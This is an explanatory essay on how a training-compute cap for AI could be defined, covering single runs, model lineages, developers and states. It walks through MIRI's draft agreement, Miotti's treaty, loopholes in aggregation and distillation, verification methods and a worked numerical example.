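# What a Training-Compute Cap Should Count: the Run, the Model's Lineage, the Developer or the State's Year

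## What a compute cap limits, and the four things it can be attached to

A training-compute cap limits the computation used to build artificial intelligence (AI) models. Developers build the leading models by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and a model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform in that time. Some proposals to slow AI development, or to stop it short of a dangerous level, limit that number.

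The same compute cap can apply to a single training run, a model together with the earlier models it was built from, everything one developer trains, or all training under one state's jurisdiction in a year. A company whose individual runs all stay under the cap might still reach it by March if the cap covered all its training for the year.

### Training compute and its present scale

A model is a large collection of numbers called weights, and training is the process of adjusting them. The model processes some data, the training program measures the errors in its output and shifts the weights slightly to reduce them, and the cycle repeats many times. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations in this process. Most of these are floating-point operations, which are arithmetic on numbers in a format that computers use for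 fractions, so the usual unit is the FLOP, or one floating-point operation.

FLOP is a quantity, not a speed. It stands to FLOP per second as kilometres stand to kilometres per hour. Heim and Koessler work through the case of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations per second at its rated speed and so gets through about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate 10²⁵ FLOP would take some 53,000 of these chips a week, and in practice more, because chips seldom reach their rated speed. (How to count operations in number formats of different precision is a separate question.)

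The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains a public database of models, estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold each year since 2020. If that trend continued, the frontier would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP by early 2026, so larger runs very probably exist without a reliable published estimate. Epoch AI's figures are uncertain because developers often publish too little for a direct calculation, and in several such cases it inferred the compute from a model's benchmark scores.

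### How developers make a model

Pre-training is the first large run. It usually starts from random weights and trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of data, producing a base model. Post-training covers every later run that changes the weights, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes pre-training as creating the model's latent abilities and the later steps as drawing them out, though he concedes that newer algorithms can blur the line between the phases.

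Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, called the teacher. Producing these outputs does not change the teacher's weights, so it looks like ordinary use of a finished model even though its purpose is to train a new one. In public debate, people use the word loosely to refer to very different things, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out.

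In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, and can train it further without asking the developer or telling anyone. Copies spread, and the developer has no practical way to recall them.

### Why operations stand in for capability, and where the proxy fails

People who want a compute cap are worried about what a model can do, and they use compute as a proxy for that. The evidence for the link comes from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between pre-training compute and a model's prediction error. With the same algorithms and data quality, more compute gives a lower error, and a lower error tends to go with greater ability.

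The practical advantages matter at least as much. Heim and Koessler note that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts and calculate it cheaply afterwards, and that outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without learning how the model works. Compute also tracks cost, so rules based on it fall mainly on the richest developers. For a cap, the strongest of these advantages is that compute can be estimated before training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, would rather limit capabilities directly. But developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and MIRI argues in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that by then it may be too late to contain a dangerous one.

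The proxy has at least three known faults. The first is that algorithms improve, so the same number of operations yields more capability each year. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and suspects that the recent pace is faster. At the threefold rate, a cap left unchanged for two years would end up allowing models that would have needed nine times as much compute at the start. This is why MIRI's draft agreement also restricts research on algorithms. The second fault is that risk does not follow compute closely. Heim and Koessler accept that some large models may pose little danger and that some small ones could pose a lot.

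Post-training is the most recent problem for compute caps. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and no more than about 14% in any case they knew of except one small robotics model. They also cited evidence, though, that post-training techniques could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Around September 2024, developers began releasing reasoning models, which learn in post-training to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates, roughly and from limited data, that the new methods let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold for the same performance. It also concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many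 useful tasks.

The advice changed accordingly. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, proposed counting by default all computation that directly contributes to updating a deployed model's weights, with specific exclusions. They say they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier. They still regard compute as the best available proxy before deployment, because other measures do worse on the qualities a regulator needs.

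GPT-5 is weaker evidence against compute as a proxy than it looks, because the comparison with GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop, including experiments, since OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch also suggests that a larger model may generate training data for a smaller one, and asks whether the larger model's training should then count as well. The usual figure leaves out both the experiments and any such training of a larger model, so part of the proxy's apparent failure comes from the choice of what to count.

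By late 2026 people had proposed measures other than compute for slowing AI down. Pachocki proposed common limits on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text in data it has not trained on, so lower is better. He acknowledges that developers use different test data, and that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees this in OpenAI's own graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 lie close together despite almost three years of progress. He also quotes a staff member of the evaluation organisation METR, speaking personally, who prefers perplexity to compute alone because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from getting more out of each operation.

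Others would limit capabilities directly. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes pacing the last of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety than cap compute, and the essay gives no concrete values for those thresholds. Compute is attractive for a cap because a developer can calculate it before starting a run, which is not true of either alternative.

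### A cap and a reporting threshold

A compute cap is a limit that developers may not exceed. Most existing rules that mention training compute instead use it as a threshold. Developers may cross the threshold, but doing so triggers duties such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities.

MIRI's draft agreement contains both. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must declare the run, get approval in advance and accept monitoring. Models from before the agreement stay legal, and their owners may continue post-training them up to the 10²³ limit. The 10²⁴ limit is low by present standards. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and that a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

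A mistake does more harm under a cap than under a threshold. If a threshold catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on tests. A cap prevents the same model from being built, so nobody finds out that it was harmless. For this reason, Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a first filter, with closer examination deciding what restrictions a model needs. They would allow precautionary measures based on compute if the regulator can lift them later. MIRI responds to the same uncertainty by arguing that the limit should sit well below today's frontier, since nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous system would take. The disagreement is largely about whether examination after training would come in time, which measuring FLOP cannot settle.

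Developers also have much more to gain from exploiting a vague definition of what counts toward the total under a cap than under a reporting threshold, because staying below the cap lets them build a model that competitors may not, while staying below the threshold only saves some paperwork. A definition that is good enough for reporting may therefore be too loose for a prohibition.

### The general form of a cap

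Every compute cap has the same skeleton. Call any piece of computation that someone runs for the purpose of developing a model a job: a pre-training run, a short experiment, a batch of data generation. Let c(j) be the number of FLOP that job j uses. A cap picks out a set of jobs, S, and fixes a limit, L, and the rule is

Σ c(j) ≤ L, where the sum runs over every job j in S.

Some caps add a period. In that case S contains only the jobs, or the parts of jobs, that run within the period, and the count returns to zero when the next one begins. The running record of the sum is a ledger. What a cap attaches to, its unit, comes down to the rule for filling S, and there are four main candidates:

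- For a training run, S holds the operations of one computation that adjusts a model's weights. Each new run opens a new ledger. Where one run ends and another begins is open to dispute, for instance when post-training follows pre-training after a pause.
- For a lineage, S holds the jobs that produced a model and also those that produced its ancestors. An ancestor may be a model whose weights the new one started from (weight descent) or a model whose outputs it trained on (data descent), and a rule may recognise either link or both.
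- For a developer, S holds all the training jobs of one company or laboratory, normally within a period. The broadest version takes in all research and development compute, including experiments and runs that the developer abandoned.
- For a state, S holds the training jobs of everyone for whom that state answers, over a period such as a calendar year.

Whether any of these sets should include the compute used to serve users is a separate question. A cap can also be a share of compute instead of a FLOP total. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their compute, that an independent auditor verify the disclosures, and that the companies then limit capabilities research to 15% of their compute. This is a cap on the developer, and it still needs a rule for which jobs count as capabilities research.

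A pre-training run in a company's data centre counts at once toward the totals for that run, for every later model with a recognised line of descent from it, for the company and for the state. These totals don't all nest inside one another, because a developer's year ends in December and a state's authority ends at its borders, while a lineage can pass through several developers, countries and years.

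### One worked example

In this invented example, amounts are in units of 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers A and C work in state X, and developer B works in state Y.

| Year | Developer and state | Job | Compute (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | A, in X | Training the teacher model T | 3 |
| This year | A, in X | 800 small experiments | 8 |
| This year | A, in X | One abandoned run | 1 |
| This year | A, in X | Pre-training the base model M0 | 2 |
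| This year | A, in X | Generating training data with T | 0.5 |
| This year | A, in X | Post-training M0 into M1, whose weights A publishes | 0.5 |
| This year | C, in X | C's own training | 3 |
| Next year | A, in X | Training M1 further into M2 | 1 |
| Next year | B, in Y | Training M1 further into M3 | 1 |

The limit for every unit is 5, meaning 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a tenth of the estimate for Grok 4. Using one number for all four units is artificial, since a negotiator would hardly give a whole state the same allowance as a single run, but it means that any difference between the results comes from the choice of S. The 800 experiments average 10²³ FLOP each, too small to attract notice individually. Post-training uses a quarter as much compute as pre-training, well above the 1% that was normal before reasoning models. M2 and M3 start from identical weights and use the same amount of compute,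 but they come from different developers in different states.

Three tests apply to each unit. One is resistance to evasion, which depends on how much training a developer can do that adds to a model's capability but falls outside S, while keeping to the letter of the rule. This kind of evasion uses gaps in what the rule counts, so it doesn't require hiding chips. The obvious places to look for it are experiments, teacher models and post-training.

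The units also differ in the data they require. Counting compute for one run takes little more than the records of the machines that performed it. Counting it for a lineage also takes a trustworthy history of where the starting weights and training data came from, which may go back years and involve other companies. Counting it for a state requires knowing about every developer the state is responsible for, including those that never voluntarily report their compute.

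The remaining test is how a cap handles open-weight release. When A publishes M1, developers everywhere get the result of A's computation, but only A has the full record of it. B can train M3 from the published weights without ever dealing with A, so a rule for B's ledger has to set how much of A's past compute, if any, counts toward B's total.

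## One training run as the unit

A cap on single training runs requires only short records kept by one operator, but the hard part is deciding what counts as one run.

### Where a run begins and ends

If c(t) is the number of FLOP in the t-th step of training, that is, in one correction of the weights, a run from step a to step b uses

c(a) + c(a+1) + … + c(b).

Every training step is the same kind of operation, so the arithmetic does not determine where a run starts or ends. People choose those points for practical reasons, such as how long they have booked the chips.

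Pauses are the most ordinary case where it is unclear whether training is one run or two. Machines fail, so training programs regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and whatever else the program needs to continue. After a failure, the developer loads the latest checkpoint and resumes training, and nobody would call that a second run. But a developer who stops in March and loads the same file in June has technically done the same thing, and might well call June's work a new run.

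Developers also go back to earlier checkpoints when training has gone wrong. Suppose a run has used 3 units of compute, and the developer returns to the checkpoint saved at 2 units and trains from there until the steps leading to the final weights total 5 units. The chips have then performed 6 units of compute. Under a cap of 5, the run is legal if only the steps that led to the final weights count, and illegal if all the compute counts.

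Changing the data midway through a run raises a different problem, because many rules treat pre-training and later training differently. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that both stages use the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects. If a developer moves gradually from general text to mathematics and code, there is no obvious point at which pre-training ends.

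A developer can also build a model in parts. One way is to train several copies from a common starting point and average their weights. Another, which Pistillo and Villalobos call model expansion, is to reuse a small trained model as part of a larger one and train only the new parts. If four copies take 3 units of compute each, the merged model takes about 12 units in total, but no single job uses more than 3 because averaging takes very little compute.

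Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to say what belongs to a training run, because some of the chips involved don't update the weights. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, lists 32 chips that were used only to score answers during each reinforcement learning stage of the smaller model. Training needed those scores, so there is a good case for counting the chips, but a rule limited to operations that change weights would leave them out.

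### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

The draft agreement by MIRI's technical governance team, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" (here, its weights), by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. The definition covers pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and curriculum training, in which the developer changes the data in a planned order. It also covers large hyperparameter searches, which are series of trial runs with different settings.

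This means a planned change of data does not end a run. A pause doesn't seem to end one either, since Article IV lets the agreement's technical body halt a run until the body considers it safe "for the training run to proceed". Articles II and IV don't cover rewinding or merging separately trained parts.

The draft counts either the operations a developer actually performed, in whatever format, or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A developer therefore can't lower the count by switching to less precise arithmetic.

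The draft defines pre-training as the run that first optimises the weights on large datasets, before any adaptation to a task or domain. Post-training is any later training run, and any training of a model that existed before the agreement. A pre-training run may use up to 10²⁴ FLOP, but a post-training run only 10²³. According to the notes to Article IV, the lower limit is meant for models from before the agreement, between 50 and 100 of which had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. But as written, it applies to every post-training run, including those on new models. Developers of new models therefore have a reason to classify as much reinforcement learning as possible as pre-training, and the definition leaves room for this because it includes reinforcement-based optimisation done before adaptation.

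Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state must send the technical body a declaration containing all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of total FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve in writing while on site, and they check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body can ask for checkpoints. It can also license runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

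An earlier, more lenient version, *Article IV* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counted thirty days without an answer as approval, although the international body could extend the period. Under the later text, a run cannot start until someone has examined it. In both versions, developers need neither permission nor a report for runs below 10²² FLOP.

### Miotti's cap on systems

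*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but applies it to AI systems. States would prohibit developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using any system above the limit, measured by "the compute required to develop" it. Training runs appear only in an example, where a state's emergency plan includes stopping a run before or just after it crosses the limit.

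This wording has an advantage over MIRI's. Splitting the training of one system into several runs would not obviously help a developer, since each run is part of developing the system. The prohibition also covers the finished system, so a state that discovers an illegal model after training can still act against whoever holds it.

The weakness is that Miotti does not define the compute required to develop a system. It could include failed experiments or the training of a teacher model. "Required" might also mean the least compute that would have sufficed, which could be well below what the developer used. The treaty's general definition of compute is broad enough to include the resources used to deploy and run models. In the formula Σ c(j) ≤ L, Miotti fixes L but leaves S open, so a developer and an inspector could each choose S in good faith and get totals that differ several-fold.

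### Whether successive runs add up

Suppose a developer takes a model that existed before MIRI's agreement and post-trains it eleven times, using 0.95 × 10²³ FLOP each time. Each run is below the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP, but together they use 1.045 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the agreement allows for training a new model in one run.

This is legal under the wording of the operative articles. Article IV forbids "any post-training run exceeding" the limit, in the singular, and Article II defines post-training as "a training run executed after a model's pre-training", so the limit applies to each run separately. Article V expressly bars states from breaking up chip clusters to escape monitoring. Articles II and IV have no similar clause for runs, and a lawyer would probably argue that the omission is deliberate.

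The drafters seem to have had a total in mind. The report's body describes the limits on training as "operationalized as total training FLOP", and the notes to Article II describe Article IV's thresholds in terms of "the total operations used to train an AI". MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement omits the word "run" from the two prohibitions and describes them as a ban on post-training above 10²³ and on any training above 10²⁴. Treaty lawyers also read a text in light of its purpose, so they might count eleven runs planned together as one "computational process".

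However, a plain total would not work for old models. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, was over 10²⁴ before anyone signed the agreement, so a total counted from the model's beginning would forbid all further training, though the draft clearly permits some. The drafters probably intended all post-training of an old model since the agreement took effect to stay within 10²³ FLOP, but neither article contains that rule. For new models, the two readings give different results even when no run is split, because one pre-training run at its limit followed by one post-training run at its limit totals 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

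Advance approval offers some protection because each of the eleven runs is above 10²² FLOP, so American and Chinese inspectors would see the same model repeatedly, and either could refuse approval. But this protection depends on the inspectors' judgement, not the cap, and doesn't apply to runs below 10²² FLOP. Together, 106 runs of 0.95 × 10²² FLOP would also slightly exceed 10²⁴, and the technical body would have no declarations from which to calculate the total.

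Splitting a computation doesn't reduce the compute it needs, though. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities, and Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, whether in one run or a hundred. The gap in the wording matters mostly inside the large monitored facilities, where inspectors would have to look for chains of small runs as well as big ones.

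### What an aggregation clause would have to say

An aggregation clause is a rule for when several runs count as one. It needs to settle at least four things.

The first question is which weights connect the runs. The better test covers every run whose resulting weights go into the final model, wholly or in part. The more obvious test, whether a later run starts from an earlier run's weights, joins the eleven runs but misses copies trained side by side and then averaged, because neither copy starts from the other. The better test needs some limit on how far back it reaches, or it will count the model's whole lineage instead of one run.

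Purpose is harder to use as a test of whether two runs should count as one. A hospital that adapts a general model to read medical notes is not continuing the general model's training in any sense relevant to a cap, and a purpose test would keep the compute for its small run from being added to the general model's total. But the developer states the purpose, and can improve a model's general ability through a series of runs that each have a narrow stated purpose. I think purpose works better as an exemption that the developer has to justify than as a condition the regulator has to prove.

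The clause must also specify whose runs it joins. If it joins only runs by the same company, two affiliates can take turns training a model, so it has to cover companies under common control and companies that act together. If it joins runs by anyone, strangers who train a developer's published weights could use up its allowance. Cloud computing can also make split runs hard to detect. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) compares splitting a run across data centres to "structuring" in finance, where launderers break up a large payment. A cloud provider can fairly easily spot a run split across its own data centres, but several providers have trouble combining what they know.

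The last choice is the period over which compute is counted. Without a time limit, routine updates will eventually bring a model that stays in service for years up to the cap. A time limit turns the cap into a rate. If the limit of 10²³ FLOP applied to any twelve consecutive months, the developer in the example could do one run of 0.95 × 10²³ FLOP a year, and the eleventh run, which would take the total past 10²⁴, could start no sooner than ten years after the first. A calendar-year limit would be looser, because the developer could do one run in December and another in January. Neither version would stop the total from eventually passing 10²⁴.

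Except for adaptations the regulator has exempted, a workable clause might count as one run all training whose weights go into the same model within any twelve-month period, whether by one developer or by several under common control or acting together. This definition still leaves out teacher models and experiments.

### Remedies from the literature on loopholes

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote about thresholds that trigger duties, chiefly those in the European Union's AI Act and a former American executive order, but their remedies are also relevant to caps. The AI Act counts the "cumulative" compute used for training, and one of its recitals explicitly includes fine-tuning before deployment. They think a rule that counts all fine-tuning would be impractical, because the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. California's vetoed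 bill SB 1047 counted fine-tuning only when the starting model was already above the threshold, so a developer could have scaled up a smaller model by fine-tuning without ever coming under the bill.

They themselves propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the compute that trained the original model, "in one instance or in the aggregate". They derive the figure from a scaling law. In the data they use, a model's prediction error varies by about 1% by chance, so an improvement has to reach about 2% before one can be confident it is real. Error falls roughly with the 0.15th power of compute, so a 2% improvement takes about 14.4% more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144), which they round up to 15%.

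The words "in the aggregate" address splitting, but a percentage does not suit a cap on old models very well. The eleven runs together equal about 26% of the compute behind DeepSeek-R1, so they would count. They would fall below 15% for a model trained with more than about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and would be about 1% for one trained with 10²⁶. Developers could therefore do the most uncounted training on the largest old models. The 15% threshold is also based on the improvement that comes from more pre-training, but Pistillo and Villalobos cite a fine-tuning method that greatly improved some skills with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

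For the other loopholes they mostly propose discounts:

- A model that learns from a teacher may need up to ten times less compute, so they would lower the threshold tenfold for such models, or else cover any model whose teacher was above it.
- Model expansion saves between 20% and 76%, so a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to 5 × 10²⁵, or to 2 × 10²⁵ on a cautious view.
- A developer can also make up for less training by spending more compute on each answer the model gives. They would convert the excess into equivalent training compute and add it to the total.

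*Beyond Training* (2026), a later review, finds that existing thresholds still attach no duty to inference compute. The conversion rates are also uncertain. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure compute savings. This uncertainty is tolerable where a mistake leads to an unnecessary report, but I would not want a prohibition to depend on whether the right discount is 20% or 76%.

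### Declaring and checking a run

The basic figure in a declaration is the FLOP estimate. *Thomson* follows the European Commission's hardware method, which multiplies four numbers: the chips in use, the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the average fraction of that speed they achieve. For blocks of work on different numbers of chips or in different periods, the developer adds up the results. MIRI's figure for 16 H100s comes out of the same calculation:

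16 chips × 631,000 seconds × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.5 ≈ 10²² FLOP.

Adding successive runs is easy once someone has decided which ones belong together. The fraction of peak speed is the least certain input. For its larger model, *Thomson* relies partly on fractions measured while training the smaller one.

An inspector also needs evidence that the declaration is true. Heim and Koessler note that outsiders can check compute without seeing a developer's code or data, but MIRI asks for the code and data because its inspectors also have to check the training techniques. Article VII adds evidence from the chips, including measurements of power and network traffic, as well as repeat runs of declared work to see whether the results match.

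Some of these methods detect a large run much more easily than a chain of small ones. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a detector that looks for signs of training in a data centre's electricity use, with a false-alarm rate set at 1%. The detector treats small training and fine-tuning jobs as part of the background. That is sensible when looking for one large run, but a run split into small jobs could pass as noise. The tests also rely on simulated traces, and a real inspector would need background data known to be free of training, or a substitute for it.

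Records on the chips are harder to evade by splitting a run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a scheme in which chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights during training, and an inspector later examines a sample of the chips. The paper proves that a developer can't lower the chance of detection by using more chips for less time each, whether the chips work simultaneously or one group after another. Each chip then holds fewer snapshots, but more chips hold them, and the inspector needs to find only one. The proof assumes a rule-breaking run whose total compute is known, so it can't help an inspector who finds eleven sets of snapshots and has no rule for adding up their compute.

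Inspectors can also work by elimination, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls compute accounting. The operator shows how it used its chip time until too little remains unexplained for a violation. The share that may remain unexplained depends on the period. On MIRI's assumptions about speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a week, so an operator that has explained five-sixths of that week's chip time has ruled out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP within it. Over a year the same chips perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so ruling out 10²⁴ FLOP spread across the year means explaining all but about 0.3%. An aggregation clause with a long period stops developers from avoiding the cap by spreading out training, but it makes compliance much harder to check.

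Limits on the connections between chips avoid some of this accounting, since chips that can't exchange data quickly can't take part in one large run. These limits are less effective against small runs that fit within a single group of chips.

### The case for the run

Despite these gaps, the run has an important advantage for a prohibition, because developers can forecast it. Pistillo and Villalobos quote Recital 112 of the AI Act, which notes that training takes considerable planning and an allocation of compute in advance.

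A regulator can also stop a run before the finished model exists. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, favour compute limits largely for this reason, and propose building them into the hardware so that a run would halt even if no official had noticed it. Automatic halting is attractive because runs can be fast. At MIRI's assumed rate, 10,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, so an inspector who only monitors runs has roughly a day to notice, decide and act. Most of the protection therefore has to come from approval before the run starts.

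### The worked example

Figures here and in the table are in units of 10²⁵ FLOP. A's largest run this year, the pre-training of M0, used 2, and the limit is 5. Training the teacher T last year used 3. Both runs are legal, as are all the smaller ones. The table shows how the verdict on the three post-trained models changes with the rule. Its last row follows MIRI in setting the post-training limit at a tenth of the main one.

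| Rule | M1 (A) | M2 (A) | M3 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run alone, limit 5 | 0.5, legal | 1, legal | 1, legal |
| Runs on the same weights added, same developer only, limit 5 | 2.5, legal | 3.5, legal | 1, legal |
| Runs on the same weights added, any developer, limit 5 | 2.5, legal | 3.5, legal | 3.5, legal |
| Each post-training run alone, limit 0.5 | 0.5, legal | 1, illegal | 1, illegal |

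Aggregation doesn't change any verdict here, but it restricts what A can do next. If runs are aggregated, A can train M2 by only 1.5 more before reaching the limit; otherwise, it can keep adding runs of up to 5 indefinitely. The separate post-training limit is stricter in this case, and it applies to A and B in the same way without requiring anyone to check M1's history.

None of these rules adds T's 3 units to the models trained on its data. Generating that data took another 0.5 units, which aren't counted because the work changed no weights. The 800 experiments are harder to classify because MIRI's definition includes large hyperparameter searches. If A ran them as one search, they might count as a single run of 8 units, well over the limit.

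## Which earlier models count as a model's ancestors

A cap on lineages adds the compute of a model's ancestors to the model's own. The teacher T's 3 units may now count against every later model that learned from T, depending on which earlier models the rule treats as ancestors and how much of their compute it adds.

### A lineage as a graph

A lineage can be drawn as a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a model or a dataset, and an arrow runs from u to v if someone used u to make v. Let w(v) be the compute of the jobs that made v from its immediate sources, and let Anc(v) be the set of all points from which one can reach v by following arrows. The ledger of v is then

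L(v) = w(v) + Σ w(u), where the sum runs over every u in Anc(v).

Since Anc(v) is a set, each ancestor enters the sum once, however many paths lead from it to v. Adding up the ledgers of a model's immediate parents instead would count shared ancestors more than once when branches merge. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 2 units of compute (again in units of 10²⁵ FLOP), makes two specialised versions with 0.5 units each, and averages their weights. Training used 3 units in total, but the parents' ledgers add up to 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 because both include the base. Each further round of splitting and merging would double the base's contribution, so after ten rounds its 2 units would count as 2,048.

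### Weights, data and experiments

In weight descent, the new model starts with everything the earlier one had learned. A merged model inherits this way from each model it combines, and a large model built around a smaller one inherits from the smaller one.

In data descent, the student gets only the teacher's outputs, such as text or scores. Erben and colleagues split the compute behind synthetic data into three parts: training the teacher, running it to produce the data, and training the student. Human-written text requires only the last part.

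Running the teacher can be the largest item in the count. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. By Erben and colleagues' figures, choosing one move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on that move took about 10¹¹, so a count that left out data generation would have omitted more than 99% of the compute. AlphaGo Zero was its own teacher, because games played by earlier versions trained later ones. Treating each saved version as a separate point in the graph avoids double counting.

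Experiments are the weakest form of descent. The final model inherits none of the trial models' weights or outputs, only a setting chosen by comparing them, such as how far each correction should shift the weights. Picking the best of 800 settings passes on less than ten bits of information, since ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 options. Those few bits can still save a great deal of compute, and whether experiments belong in a ledger at all is a separate dispute.

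### Published definitions

The widest definition comes from an informal proposal for regulating large training runs, which counts all the computation in a run's causal history back to before September 2021. That includes computation used for base models, for any models that may have generated some of the training data, and for the ancestors of all of these. The proposal's safe harbour excuses a developer from further accounting if the run starts from random numbers and uses only material that provably existed before September 2021, joined together in random order.

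This definition covers almost every route by which one model can help another, and the safe harbour gives developers a fairly easy way to show that they have nothing more to declare. A dated archive is easier to check than a claim about who wrote a text, and language models produced very little of the web before the cutoff date. But a model trained inside the safe harbour has no data on later events, and a developer who wants newer text has to account for a history that nobody recorded. The safe harbour also doesn't cover how the developer selected the old material. If a strong model picked the most instructive tenth of the archive, the new model would benefit from that model's judgement, yet every passage would still pass the date test.

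The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the AI-risk nonprofit Future of Life Institute, would stop the count at a human contribution instead of a date. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines the "compute causal graph" of an AI output as all the digital computations whose results, had they been different, could have changed that output. He would leave out a computation only if there is a clear reason to believe it had no influence. The count runs backwards through training, data preparation and any AI-written inputs, "cut off where a human has provided a significant change to the input".

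In Aguirre's examples, a fine-tuned model's total includes the compute used to train its base model, to prepare the fine-tuning data and to do the fine-tuning. A distilled model's total includes the compute used to train both the larger model and the distilled one. For a model trained on human-written data, the total is the figure developers already report. His illustrative limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the estimate for Grok 4.

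The definition gives no measure of "significant". Annotators might correct one answer in ten, or rewrite every answer while keeping its reasoning. Under a cap, developers would look for the smallest human step that qualifies, because it would exclude all of the teacher's training compute from the count. The definition also leaves out trials that developers discard on human judgement, but it would count the same trials if an AI system did the choosing.

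In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) would count all the compute a developer uses upstream of the final system, even if the work was not strictly needed or was far removed from the final training run. Miotti's treaty leaves that point open. The rule's main purpose is to close what they call the distillation loophole, in which a developer uses little compute to train a model on a teacher's outputs and leaves the teacher's training out of the count.

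Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million excluded the training of DeepSeek-R1, which they describe as one of V3's teachers. Each point in the graph has to be a specific set of weights, because DeepSeek built the published R1 on V3's base model, and a graph of product names would make each model an ancestor of the other.

A developer can apply this rule largely from its own records, but the rule can leave out compute that others used to train the models it builds on. Casper and colleagues exempt freely available resources, which would exclude the compute used to train models with published weights. For closed models that belong to someone else, they would let developers estimate the compute behind their queries. On the most natural reading, that covers generating the data but not training the supplier's model. Two identical student models could then have very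 different compute totals because one developer trained its own teacher and the other paid to query another company's. Their definition of a developer includes several companies in a formal partnership, but not a supplier and its ordinary customers.

Erben and colleagues use a much narrower definition for the European Union's reporting threshold. They count only the computation that directly updates the final model's weights and the computation that creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. If a frozen teacher scores the student's answers during training, the compute used for scoring therefore counts, but the compute used to train the teacher does not. The compute a teacher used earlier to write a stored dataset does not count either, because other developers could train on that dataset too. If the teacher and the student learn from each other, the training of both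 counts.

They acknowledge a tension with Recital 111 of the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also count it, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

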